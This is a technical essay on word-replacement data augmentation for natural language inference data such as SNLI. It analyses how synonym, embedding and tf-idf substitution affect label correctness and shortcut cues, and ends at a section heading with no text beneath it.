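Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, used a LibreOffice thesaurus, derived from WordNet, that ranks a word's synonyms by how close they are to its most common meaning. The probability of replacing r words was proportional to pʳ, and the probability of choosing the synonym at rank s was proportional to qˢ, with p = q = 0.5. If r and s start at one, half of the copies have one replacement, a quarter have two, and the average is two regardless of the text's length. Half of all replacements use the top-ranked synonym, which favours the right synonym when the writer used the word in its most common sense.

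Wei and Zou's EDA replaces a number of words proportional to the text's length, n = αl for a text of l words. It skips stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and picks each synonym at random, with equal probability. They recommend α = 0.05 for training sets of up to about 2,000 examples and 0.1 for larger ones. In one of their outputs, EDA replaced "sad" with "lamentable", which is fine, but turned "the back roads of life" into "the backward road of life", because WordNet supplied a synonym for a different sense of "back" and the singular form of "roads".

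For synonyms, nlpaug again changes 30% of the words by default. It skips determiners such as "the" and replaces each chosen word with a random synonym that matches its part of speech. With WordNet as the source, nlpaug can choose a word that has no synonyms. It leaves that word unchanged, which brings the actual rate below 30%.

| Method | Words replaced per text | Choice of substitute |
|---|---|---|
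| Zhang and colleagues, thesaurus | about 2 on average, at any length | top-ranked synonym half the time |
| Wei and Zou, WordNet | 5% or 10% | any synonym, with equal chance |
| nlpaug, WordNet or PPDB | up to 30%, at most 10 words | any candidate of the same part of speech |
| nlpaug, word2vec | 30%, at most 10 words | any of the 100 nearest neighbours |

In a 20-word text, Wei and Zou's settings change one or two words, and nlpaug's change about six. Nguyen does not report which rate the SNLI experiment used.

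### One hypothesis, three sources

Nguyen quotes an SNLI pair with the premise "People wait for their luggage at an airport" and the hypothesis "Men are waiting for their luggage". The label is neutral because the people may or may not be men. The table shows the kinds of copies that the three sources can produce by changing one word of the hypothesis at a time. The WordNet substitutes come from its synsets for "man", "wait" and "luggage", while the word2vec and PPDB substitutes are illustrations rather than logged output.

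| Source | Altered hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Women are waiting for their luggage | label kept |
| word2vec | People are waiting for their luggage | label changed to entailment |
| word2vec | Men are waited for their luggage | ungrammatical |
| WordNet | Men are waiting for their baggage | label kept |
| WordNet | Humans are waiting for their luggage | label changed to entailment |
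| WordNet | Men are waitress for their luggage | ungrammatical |
| PPDB | Men are waiting for their bags | label kept |
| PPDB | Individuals are waiting for their luggage | label changed to entailment |
| PPDB | Men are awaiting for their luggage | ungrammatical |

WordNet lists "humans" as a synonym for "man" because "man" can mean humankind, and "waitress" as a synonym for "wait" because "to wait" can mean to serve at table. The sentence with "humans" is more harmful because the error is harder to spot. A reader skimming the new data would notice "Men are waitress", but would have to compare "Humans are waiting for their luggage" with the premise to see the problem.

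Substituting "women" keeps the label correct here only because the premise contains the word "people". If the premise were that men were waiting, the original pair would be an entailment, but the copy would be a contradiction. The program cannot distinguish these cases because it processes only the hypothesis.

### Why inference labels break so easily

In topic or sentiment classification, replacing "man" with "woman" usually leaves the label unchanged. In SNLI it can change the label, because annotators are told to treat both sentences as descriptions of the same event. If the premise has a man playing with a dog, a hypothesis about a woman or a cat contradicts it. The effect of such replacements is predictable enough that Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built a test set from them in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They changed one word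 in each SNLI premise they used and made the result the hypothesis. Synonyms and broader words were meant to give entailments. Antonyms and words of the same category, such as "saxophone" and "electric guitar", were meant to give contradictions. After crowd workers checked the labels, the set contained 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs.

A stricter cut-off on cosine similarity does not remove these swaps. Glockner and colleagues grouped pairs of contradicting words by the similarity of their ordinary pre-trained vectors, and some pairs scored above 0.9. An inference model that kept those vectors fixed labelled 46% of the examples correctly when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20% when it was above 0.9. Embedding replacement is therefore most likely to create, and mislabel, the contradictions that such a model already gets wrong most often.

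Such copies could teach a model false relations between words. Glockner and colleagues found that another model, ESIM, got 40% of the examples right when the SNLI training data had no contradiction with the same pair of words, and 98.5% when it had at least 100. Models evidently learn these relations from examples. If a developer adds thousands of sentence pairs labelled "entailment" in which one sentence has "man" where the other has "woman", a model may learn that false relation too.

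Replacing a word with a broader or narrower one causes a less obvious error. In their survey, Li and colleagues treat replacement by a hypernym, a broader word such as "animal" for "dog", as a way of keeping the meaning, and warn against hyponyms, narrower words such as "poodle". In natural language inference, the effect depends on the label. If "A dog is running" is true, "An animal is running" must also be true, so a broader word makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy and a narrower word makes it harder.

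| Original label | Broader word in the hypothesis | Narrower word in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | label holds | can become neutral or contradiction |
| Neutral | can become entailment | can become contradiction |
| Contradiction | can become neutral or entailment | label holds |

For example, if the premise is "A couple drinking wine", the hypothesis "A couple drinking champagne" might be true but doesn't have to be, and Glockner and colleagues' test set labels that pair as neutral. Switching to a more general word can also change the label. If the premise is about a dog and the hypothesis "A cat is running" is a contradiction, changing "cat" to "animal" can turn it into an entailment.

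Negation reverses whether a broader or a narrower word preserves entailment. "Nobody is moving" implies "Nobody is swimming", but not the reverse. *NeuralLog* (2021) describes a system that reasons by replacing words. It allows a broader word ("swim" to "move") or a narrower one ("flower" to "rose") only where the grammar ensures that the new sentence follows from the original. The replacement programs do not check for this, and hypotheses with "nobody" are among those a developer most wants to change.

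### How often the meaning and the label survive

Published estimates vary enormously, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) reports some of the most favourable. A classifier trained on all the labelled data gave EDA's altered texts their original label in 95.0%, 97.1% and 87.2% of cases on three datasets. In a broadly similar check of their own, Wei and Zou plotted a trained network's internal representations of the original and altered sentences and found that the two lay close together.

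This kind of check is unreliable when the classifier uses shortcuts. If the classifier predicts a contradiction whenever "sleeping" appears, it will give the old label to any copy that keeps the word, however the rest of the sentence has changed. The check therefore needs people, or at least a model that doesn't depend on the same cues.

Human ratings differ according to the question. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that uses counter-fitted neighbours. Judges compared 100 altered SNLI examples with the originals and scored them 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar. The average was 0.86, and 0.91 for film reviews. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, instead highlighted a single changed word in a short fragment and asked whether the change preserved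 the meaning. The share of replacements with an average rating above "somewhat agree" was much lower:

| Source of substitutes | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours (TextFooler) | 24% |
| WordNet (PWWS) | 13% |
| BERT, loose similarity check | 7% |
| BERT, strict similarity check | 3% |

Hauser and colleagues suspect that judges who compare two long texts don't look closely at a few changed words. That is a plausible explanation for the high score on film reviews, but a less plausible one for SNLI, where the sentences are short. The two groups also used different datasets. WordNet did almost as well as the counter-fitted neighbours when judges saw only the two words (21% against 22%), but fell behind when they saw the context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most WordNet substitutes belong to the wrong sense of the original word.

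None of these percentages carries over directly to augmentation. An attack keeps the replacements that fool a classifier, and many of them fool it because they change the meaning. But TextFooler rejects candidates with a cosine similarity below 0.5, while nlpaug's embedding method has no such limit. A label can also remain correct when the meaning changes, as it did when "men" became "women" in the airport example. The ranking of the sources is more informative than the exact rates, and counter-fitted vectors rank above both WordNet and BERT. Hauser and colleagues also found that replacements with a higher cosine similarity were more likely to preserve the meaning. They measured this on counter-fitted vectors, where a cut-off is more useful because known antonyms are no longer close.

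### Choosing the settings

The replacement rate matters because errors accumulate. Hauser and colleagues estimate the chance that a text is still sound after r replacements as qʳ, where q is the chance after one replacement, under the simplifying assumption that replacements are independent. If q is 0.8, one replacement leaves 80% of the copies sound, two leave 64% and three leave 51%. Wei and Zou found that synonym replacement helped at low rates and hurt accuracy at high ones. An SNLI hypothesis often has only about seven words, so EDA's 10% rate replaces one word and nlpaug's 30% rate replaces about two. One replacement per copy is safer for natural language inference, and it also makes it easy to trace a wrong label to the word that caused it.

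Wei and Zou recommend 16 copies per text with 500 training examples, 8 with 2,000, and 4 with 5,000 or more. Marivate and Sefara made five. These numbers suit small datasets better than SNLI, where four copies of every training example would add more than two million pairs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Emotion Classification in Low-Resource Settings* (2024) also found that texts generated with BERT kept their original class less reliably as the number per example increased. A short hypothesis allows few good replacements, and once a program has used them, it can only repeat them or choose worse ones. One or two copies per example are a sensible start.

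A word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis can be replaced in both, instead of only in the hypothesis. If both sentences mention a man, changing "man" to "woman" in both usually preserves the relation between them, so even a replacement from the same category is usually safe. This doesn't help with "sleeping" or "nobody", which mostly have no counterpart in the premise.

The positions of the replaced words can be random or targeted. Nguyen chose positions at random, so at a rate of two words in seven, a given cue word would stay in place in about 70% of the copies, which would repeat the cue with its label. A targeted program starts from the list of cue words and always replaces one of them. To defend against attacks, Hauser and colleagues instead replaced the words that most affected the model's loss, as measured by its gradients. This method finds words the model currently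 depends on, including some it should depend on.

Targeting makes the choice of substitutes more important, because some cue words have no good ones. WordNet contains no pronouns, so it lists "nobody" only as a noun for an unimportant person, with "nonentity" and "cipher" as synonyms. A program using it could turn "Nobody is in the pool" into "Cipher is in the pool". Word vectors will probably suggest "indoors" for "outdoors". Since a cue list usually has only a few dozen entries, a developer can write the substitutes by hand ("nobody" to "no one", "sleeping" to "asleep") and use the automatic sources only for suggestions. Among words not on the list, names, numbers, negations and quantifiers such as "all" and "some" are best left unchanged. According to Li and colleagues, Coulombe ranks adverbs as the easiest to replace, followed by adjectives, nouns and verbs.

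Glockner and colleagues also automatically discarded any sentence in which the new word and an adjacent word appeared together fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This filter removes oddities such as "Michael Syria", which results from replacing "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, but it can't detect a fluent sentence with the wrong label.

### Auditing a sample

People still have to read some of the new pairs. Glockner and colleagues gave each pair to three workers and asked three yes-or-no questions, which are easier to answer consistently than a direct request for a label:

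1. Do the sentences describe the same event? If not, the label is contradiction.
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise? If it does, the label is neutral, and otherwise it is entailment.
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical? A single "yes" was enough to discard the pair.

The workers' majority answer becomes the label, which the auditor compares with the one the copy inherited. The workers should see the premise, because most of the errors described above can't be detected without it, but they should not see the inherited label. It also helps to mix in some unaltered pairs, as the raters' task in *Is BERT Really Robust?* did, because people disagree about some SNLI labels even for unaltered pairs. The error rate on those pairs is the baseline for judging the copies.

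*TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, used a simpler test for sentiment and toxicity. For each combination of attack, model and dataset, workers rated 30 altered texts from 1 to 5. The label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. One attack in the collection changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", which turned a negative review into a positive one.

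Checking thirty texts is enough to notice a method that fails most of the time, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If auditors find 20 wrong labels in a random sample of 200, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points. The sample should cover each of the three labels and each source of substitutes separately. A broader word is harmless in most entailments but risky in contradictions, so the error rate for one label can be high even when the average over all labels is low.

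The most efficient way to fix errors found in an audit is to remove the substitution that caused them, since replacing "man" with "woman" will have produced thousands of bad copies, not just the few in the sample. For the errors that remain, Bayer and colleagues suggest building a known level of uncertainty into the labels. If 10% of the copies are wrong, the developer can train on them with a target of 90% for the inherited label and split the remaining 10% between the other two labels.

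## Replacing words by tf-idf score

Tf-idf replacement, the remaining word-level method in Nguyen's study, estimates how much each word matters to its text and swaps the least important words for others that also seem unimportant. Unlike replacement by synonyms or embedding neighbours, it does not look for a substitute with roughly the same meaning. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for sorting texts by topic. It suits that task better than removing shortcuts, because it tends to leave a rare cue such as "sleeping" in place and may remove a "not" that the label depends on.

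### Term frequency and inverse document frequency

The term frequency of a word is its share of the words in one text. Google Cloud's *The ML.TF_IDF function* defines it as the word's count divided by the size of the document. The inverse document frequency measures how rare the word is across the collection. With N texts, of which df(w) contain word w, the usual definition is

idf(w) = ln(N / df(w))

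A word's tf-idf score is its term frequency (tf) in a text multiplied by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is 0 for a word that occurs in every text. The score is highest for a word that is frequent in one text and rare elsewhere.

Take a collection of three sentences: "The man is not sleeping", "The dog is not running" and "The man is running outdoors". Each has five different words, so every term frequency is 1/5. The scores for the first sentence are:

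| Word | Sentences containing it | idf | tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 2 | 0.405 | 0.081 |
| is | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 2 | 0.405 | 0.081 |
| sleeping | 1 | 1.099 | 0.220 |

In short sentences words seldom repeat, so idf alone determines the order, and the rarest word in the collection gets the highest score.

### Choosing which words to replace

For most of their text experiments, Xie and colleagues paraphrased texts by back-translation, translating them into French and back. This preserves the general meaning but gives little control over which words are kept. That is a problem for DBpedia, a dataset of Wikipedia topics, where a few keywords can determine the label. They therefore designed a rule that keeps words with high tf-idf scores.

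Let C be the highest tf-idf score in a text of n words. The program replaces the word xᵢ with probability

min(p · (C − tfidf(xᵢ)) / Z, 1), where Z = (1/n) Σⱼ (C − tfidf(xⱼ))

Dividing by Z, the average, makes the mean probability equal p, unless the cap at 1 lowers it. The highest-scoring word always has zero probability of being replaced. On DBpedia, Xie and colleagues set p to 0.7, so the program replaced up to about 70% of the words, compared with 5% or 10% in Wei and Zou's EDA.

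In the first toy sentence, C is 0.220 and Z is 0.143:

| Word | C − tf-idf | Chance of replacement, p = 0.7 | Chance of replacement, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.220 | 100% | 46% |
| man | 0.139 | 68% | 29% |
| is | 0.220 | 100% | 46% |
| not | 0.139 | 68% | 29% |
| sleeping | 0 | 0% | 0% |

### Drawing the substitutes

The second stage chooses a new word for each position. Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid inserting keywords, which could change the topic, so they scored every word in the vocabulary across the whole collection:

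S(w) = freq(w) · idf(w)

Here freq(w) is the word's frequency in the collection. The program draws word w with probability (S_max − S(w)) / Z′, where S_max is the highest score and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the toy collection, Z′ is 3.06:

| Words | Occurrences of each | S(w) | Chance of drawing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, is | 3 | 0 | 36% |
| man, not, running | 2 | 0.811 | 9% |
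| sleeping, dog, outdoors | 1 | 1.099 | 0% |

The program can turn "The man is not sleeping" into "Is man the running sleeping". In this example, it kept "man" by chance and "sleeping" because its rule requires it. The program selects "not" for replacement 68% of the time but occasionally draws "not" again as the substitute, so the word disappears from about 61% of the copies.

The program chooses substitutes by a weighted draw, and in a large collection the weights are nearly equal. *A Visual Survey of Data Augmentation in NLP* (Chaudhary, 2020) instead describes the substitutes as the words with the lowest scores. If a word occurs at most once per text and in a fraction x of the texts, S(w) is proportional to −x ln x, which peaks when x is about 37%. In the toy collection, a word that occurs once is in a third of the texts, close to that peak, so the program never draws it. In a real collection,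 a word in one text out of 10,000 has a score close to zero, so it has almost the highest possible chance of being drawn.

Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so most substitutes will be rare too. The score mainly makes fairly common words less likely to be drawn, and it cannot distinguish a rare keyword from other rare words. In practice the method is close to drawing words from the vocabulary at random, and the substitutes may be unrelated to the words they replace. Li and colleagues therefore classify it as "noising" rather than paraphrasing, and warn that random substitution may change the correct label. One advantage for debiasing is that the draw does not depend on the label, so the new words do not favour any class.

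### How nlpaug's version differs

Nguyen first fitted nlpaug's tf-idf model and then ran its augmenter on the SNLI hypotheses. The library cites Xie and colleagues' paper, but its procedure is different:

| | Xie and colleagues | nlpaug defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements | varies at random, with an average near p | set in advance at 30% of the words, from 1 to 10 |
| Choice of positions | a separate draw for each word, based on tf-idf | draws based on tf-idf, then random positions if too few words have come up |
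| Highest-scoring word | always stays | can change |
| Choice of substitute | weighted draw from the whole vocabulary | equal draw from a pool of 5 candidates |

nlpaug's documentation describes the pool as the top k tokens by score, and setting k to "None" opens it to all possible tokens. A developer should look at the substitutes in a few hundred copies before generating the rest. If the pool changes little from one text to the next, the same handful of words will recur throughout the new data.

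The library also weakens the protection of high-scoring words. It goes through the candidate positions up to three times, comparing a random number with each word's probability. When it selects a word, it removes that word from the list of candidates but not its probability from the list of probabilities, so the words after it move up one place and no longer match their own probabilities.

The toy sentence shows how much this can matter. Suppose the library starts with the probabilities that Xie and colleagues' formula gives at p = 0.7, which are 1, 0.68, 1, 0.68 and 0.

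1. It selects "the" and removes it, which leaves "man", "is", "not" and "sleeping".
2. It moves to the second remaining word, "is", but uses the second probability, 0.68, which belongs to "man". Suppose it selects "is" and removes it too.
3. It moves to the third remaining word, "sleeping", and uses the third probability, 1, which belongs to "is".

The library has now selected "sleeping" with probability one, although the correct probability was zero. At the end it keeps only the planned number of selected positions, so "sleeping" may still be left unchanged. If the three passes select too few words, the library fills the remaining places at random, which can also select "sleeping". Conclusions about which words the published formula protects from replacement therefore apply only loosely to Nguyen's data.

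### Rare cues stay in place

The published method is counterproductive for a developer who wants to break the link between "sleeping" and contradiction. According to the published counts for SNLI, "sleeping" appears in roughly 1.2% of hypotheses and has an idf of about 4.4, while "man" has an idf of at most 2.3. "Sleeping" therefore has the highest score in "The man is sleeping", so every copy keeps that word and the original label, even if the other three words are replaced.

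"Sleeping" can be replaced when a hypothesis contains an even rarer word. Suppose "astronaut" occurs in one hypothesis out of 1,000, and "the" and "is" each occur in half of them. In "The astronaut is sleeping", the formula would keep "astronaut" and, with p = 0.7, replace "sleeping" in nearly half of the copies. "Nobody" is less likely to become replaceable, because it is rarer than "sleeping".

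The method has more effect on common cues such as "for" and "to", which correlate with the neutral label. These words usually score lower than the nouns and verbs around them, so tf-idf replacement will remove them from many copies. It will often make the sentence ungrammatical, as when it replaces "for" in "The man is waiting for a bus".

Keeping the rarest word makes sense for topic classification, because an article that mentions a "midfielder" is probably about football. But for inference, a word's rarity doesn't indicate whether it is a legitimate reason for the label. The cue list from the first step contains that information, but neither version of the algorithm uses it.

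### Losing "not"

Replacing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the premise describes a man asleep on a sofa, "The man is not sleeping" is a contradiction. Replacing "not" with "already" gives "The man is already sleeping", which the premise entails but which is still labeled a contradiction. Most randomly drawn words produce nonsense instead, such as "The man is tambourine sleeping". Such sentences can also mislead a classifier, which may learn to predict contradiction when the premise and hypothesis both mention sleep.

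How often this happens depends on how common "not" is in the collection. Most long film reviews contain the word at least once, so its idf is low and the program replaces it often. The word can be rarer in inference data, where it may have a high idf. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) examined eight datasets and found that in seven of them only 0.8% to 16% of sentences contain negation, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English.

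In the SNLI hypothesis "The man is not smiling", the chance of replacing "not" rises with the word's frequency across hypotheses. Suppose "the" and "is" each occur in half of all hypotheses, "man" in a tenth and "smiling" in one in 200. With p = 0.7, the formula gives "not" a 19% chance of replacement if it occurs in 1% of hypotheses, and a 77% chance if it occurs in 16%. Even a 19% chance would affect many copies in a dataset the size of SNLI.

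Losing a negation does not always change the label. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) summarises earlier work on inference datasets, which found that deleting the negation often leaves the answer unchanged. But neither version of the algorithm can identify the cases where losing the negation does change the label. Negation is also itself a cue to the label. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions. Random replacement weakens this cue, but partly by creating sentences with the wrong label.

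The simplest precaution is to exclude negations from replacement. nlpaug accepts a list of words to skip and a pattern that can cover all contractions ending in "n't". The list must match how the program splits words. If the program treats "isn't" as a single word, an entry for "n't" will not protect it. Excluding "nobody" also keeps a strong cue in every copy, so a developer should replace that word by hand.

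A developer can use the benchmarks described in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* to check whether a trained classifier still handles negation. Their creators took 500 pairs from each of three inference datasets, including SNLI, and negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. Annotators then labelled the new pairs from scratch.

### What consistency training adds

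Xie and colleagues did not add their altered texts to the training set with the old labels. They used consistency training, which penalises a model for giving different predictions on a text x and its altered copy x̂. The model minimizes

−(average of log p_θ(y|x) over labelled texts) + λ · (average of CE(p_θ̃(·|x), p_θ(·|x̂)) over unlabelled texts)

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far the second prediction is from the first, and θ̃ is a fixed copy of the current parameters θ. Because θ̃ is fixed, training only moves the prediction for the text with replaced words towards the prediction for the original text. The weight λ was 1 in most of the experiments.

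The second term needs no labels, so training can include a large amount of unlabelled text. On DBpedia, a randomly initialised model trained on 140 labelled examples had an error rate of 41.14%, which fell to 7.24% with consistency training on the rest of the training texts. With a large BERT model, the error rate fell from 1.68% to 1.09%. These figures measure the combined effect of the altered copies and the unlabelled texts. They are also ordinary test errors, so they don't show whether the models relied less on shortcuts.

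Xie and colleagues explain the benefit by treating each text as a point, joined by a line to every copy the program could make from it. Consistency training can spread a label along a chain of these lines, while adding labelled copies spreads it only to the direct neighbours of the labelled texts. This explanation holds only if altering a text doesn't change its label. Replacing "not" can connect an entailment to a contradiction, and the wrong label then spreads further.

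Nguyen added the altered hypotheses to the original data and trained as usual. This method does not use the unlabelled text, and it sets a more rigid target for each copy. If the model gives the original hypothesis a 70% chance of being a contradiction, the copy's target is also 70% in consistency training, whereas an appended copy has a target of 100% for its label, even if that label is no longer correct. Consistency training does not fix a copy whose label has become wrong, since the target is still the model's prediction for the original, but a developer can limit the damage by lowering λ.

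Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the two approaches mathematically for linear regression. With N examples, d features and noise of variance σ², the expected excess error when alterations preserve the correct answer is

- (d − d_aug)σ²/N with strict consistency
- (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N with appended copies

Here d_aug is the number of independent directions in which the alterations change the data, and d′ lies between 0 and d_aug. Strict consistency forces the model to ignore all the altered directions, so it has less to learn from the same examples. Yang and colleagues also found that consistency had an advantage when alterations slightly changed the correct answer, provided λ was well chosen. Their neural network experiments used images, so the result is only indirect evidence about text.

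The closest evidence for text comes from *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (Lowell, Lipton and colleagues, 2020). They replaced 30% of the words with words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, which is close to what the tf-idf draw does in a large collection. With ten labelled examples per class and a consistency penalty, this matched or beat back-translation on three sets of reviews. Applying the penalty to the labelled texts alone gave 20% to 48% of the gain available with all the unlabelled text. SNLI developers could therefore use consistency training without collecting new data, but would probably gain less from it. Lowell and colleagues also found that, on a separate word-tagging task, the benefit disappeared when almost all the data had labels.

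None of these experiments measured reliance on cue words, and tf-idf replacement may increase it. Consistency training makes a model ignore whatever the alterations change. If the copies of "The man is sleeping" differ in every word except "sleeping", the model learns to base its prediction on "sleeping", which is the shortcut the developer wanted to remove. To weaken that shortcut, the copies would have to change "sleeping" itself, for example to "asleep".

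## What replacement does to the link between a word and the label

Nguyen hoped that the altered SNLI hypotheses would help balance the vocabulary across the three labels, but a simple count suggests that they mostly can't. Each copy keeps its original's label, so the share of a cue's uses under each label stays the same unless the cue often replaces other words. The words that replace the cue also pick up its association with the label. Nguyen did not report label shares after augmentation, so the calculations below are inferred from how the replacement programs work.

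### Counting the uses of a cue

Suppose a cue word w occurs n times in the training texts, no more than once per text, and a share p of those uses carry label y. A developer keeps the originals and adds m altered copies of each text. In every copy, the program replaces w with probability r. The copies then contain mn(1 − r) uses of w on average, and the enlarged training set contains

K = n + mn(1 − r) = n(1 + m(1 − r))

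If the program ignores the label when it chooses words, it removes the same fraction of uses from every label. Of the K uses that remain, pK have label y, so the label share is still pK/K = p. The replacement rate and the number of copies cancel out. Even if the program replaces the cue in every copy, the originals remain, with the same label share as before.

The share can change if the program also turns other words into w. Call the number of these new uses the inflow, I, and let q be the share of them that carry label y. Then

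P(y|w) after augmentation = (pK + qI) / (K + I)

This is a weighted average of p and q, so the inflow has to be large compared with K to make much difference. For example, if there are 10,000 uses of "sitting", with Nguyen's contradiction share of 54.49%, one copy per text and a replacement rate of 0.3, then K is 17,000, of which about 9,263 are in contradictions. The table shows the effect of an inflow spread evenly over the three labels.

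| Inflow | Total uses of "sitting" | Contradiction share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,000 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 18,000 | 53.3% |
| 10,000 | 27,000 | 46.7% |
| 37,000 | 54,000 | 40.0% |

Reaching 40% requires more than two new uses of "sitting" for every old one. Replacing "sitting" in every copy would reduce K to 10,000, but the developer would still need about 22,000 new uses.

The assumption that replacement is independent of the label may not hold exactly. For example, a program that changes a larger fraction of the words in short texts will replace words at different rates across labels if hypothesis length varies by label. But even if it replaced "sitting" in 40% of the contradiction copies and only 20% of the others, the contradiction share would still be 51.6%.

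### How substitutes become cues

When the program replaces "sitting" with another word, that word appears with the label "sitting" had. In the example, the program replaces 3,000 uses, about 1,635 of them in contradictions. Suppose "seated" originally occurred 200 times, a third of them in contradictions, and replaces "sitting" in 1,000 of the 3,000 uses. Its contradiction share rises from 33% to 49%, and it becomes a cue.

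A developer could lower the share of "sitting" uses that occur in contradictions by replacing the word in the copy of every contradiction and keeping it in all other copies. With one copy per text, that share would fall to 37%. But the substitutes would gain 5,449 uses, all in contradictions, so a substitute such as "seated" could become a stronger cue than "sitting" had been. A classifier that learned both words would keep most of its shortcut.

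### How much inflow each method supplies

Replacing synonyms with a cue word does little to weaken the cue's link to a label, because synonyms tend to have the same association. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in the hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. "Sleeping" had a contradiction share of 84% and "asleep" 83%, while "tv" had 81% and "television" 83%, probably because workers expressed the same idea in different words. In their sample, "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times and "asleep" 523 times. If a program made one copy of each text, replaced 30% of the uses of each word in the copies and turned every replaced "asleep" into "sleeping", the share for "sleeping" would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

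Embedding neighbours are more varied, but each one adds very few uses of "sitting". With nlpaug's default settings, a word that has "sitting" among its 100 nearest neighbours becomes "sitting" in about 0.3% of its uses in the copies (a 30% chance of replacement times a 1% chance of that substitute). Adding 37,000 uses of "sitting" this way would require about 12 million uses of such words. SNLI has 549,367 training pairs, and the hypotheses in Proebsting and Poliak's sample average 8.1 tokens, so all the training hypotheses together contain only about 4.4 million tokens. Making more copies wouldn't help, because each new set also repeats "sitting" with its old labels.

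Some of the examples that gain a word through replacement would also be mislabeled. For example, if a program changes "standing" to "sitting" in the hypothesis of an entailment pair whose premise says that the person is standing, the "entailment" label becomes wrong.

Tf-idf replacement, as Xie and colleagues designed it, draws substitutes from the whole vocabulary. At a replacement rate of 30%, making one copy of every SNLI hypothesis requires about 1.3 million replacements. Spread evenly over a vocabulary of 28,000 words, that is about 48 new uses per word, though common words such as "sitting" get somewhat fewer. The contradiction share of "sitting" would fall only to 54.4%. For a word with 20 uses and a share of 90%, the same number of new uses would lower the share to about 57%. The method can therefore weaken rare cues, which affect few predictions, while leaving common ones almost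 unchanged. nlpaug's version draws from a much smaller pool, so most cues may gain no new uses.

Drawing substitutes in proportion to their frequency would do more. *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (2017) analyses this kind of replacement for models that predict the next word. If γ is the replacement rate, the probability of a word given the one before it becomes

(1 − γ) · p(word | previous word) + γ · p(word)

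Each word gains as many uses as it loses, and the new uses are unrelated to the neighbouring words or the label. In the copies, a cue's share would become (1 − r)p + rP(y), which is about 48% for "sitting" at r = 0.3. With the originals included, the share would be 51.3%. This effect is likely larger than that of any of Nguyen's methods, but the copies would be full of misplaced words such as "a" and "the".

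### When a swap does balance the shares

Label-preserving replacement can work well if the cue has a counterpart with the opposite association. Eisenstein describes an imaginary set of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get criticism. Suppose there are equally many reviews of each, and that 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews are positive. If a developer adds one copy of every review with the two foods swapped and the label unchanged, 50% of the reviews for each food will be positive. Every label will still be correct, because the name of the food doesn't affect the sentiment.

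The same method might suit group names in toxicity data, since swapping one group for another should rarely change whether a comment is abusive. It doesn't suit SNLI's main cues. For example, "playing" is slightly associated with entailment, but swapping it with "sitting" in the hypothesis would often change the correct label.

### Gardner and colleagues' conditions for local edits

Gardner and colleagues proved a more general result about local edits, which are small changes to existing examples. In their procedure, a person labels each edited text afresh, so the label may change. They consider two labels and again model biased data collection as people discarding examples with the "wrong" label. Two quantities determine what happens to the word, both measured over the edited texts that contain it:

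- s, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the edit changed the label.
- e is the probability that the edit added the word, rather than the word having been there before.

They show that the word's label share in the edited data is exactly one half only if the original data had no bias for that word, if s = 1/2, or if e = 1. Their formula for the new share can be rearranged as

P(y|w) after editing − 1/2 = (1 − e)(1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

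Label-preserving replacement has s = 0, so the deviation from one half shrinks only by the factor 1 − e, where e is the fraction of all uses in the copies that come from inflow. This agrees with the count above.

Setting e to 1 would make every use of a word in the edited data new, which Gardner and colleagues consider impractical for language. The remaining option is s = 1/2, so they advise dataset editors to change the label about half the time, independently of which words they change, and to keep measuring both the sensitivity and the label shares.

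They checked this on texts that people had edited. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity per word was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were associated with one of the answers, but after editing almost all were within the range expected by chance. In the IMDB film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the associations in the edited reviews looked as strong overall as those in the originals. The formula accounts for both results, because the factor 1 − 2s is 0.14 for a typical BoolQ word and −1 for IMDB, where an association keeps its strength but changes direction.

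These conditions apply to the edited texts alone. A developer who adds the edited texts to the originals needs a different value of s. If there is one edited copy per original and the word stays in place, averaging the two sets shows that s = 1/2 leaves half of the original deviation and s = 1 cancels it. The IMDB edits could therefore still be useful alongside the original reviews.

The proof assumes that the words, the edits and the label changes are independent of one another. Gardner and colleagues say that human edits can't realistically meet this assumption, and they treat the result as a guideline rather than a guarantee. If the assumption fails, editing can introduce bias into a dataset that had none.

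### Why even shares may not be enough

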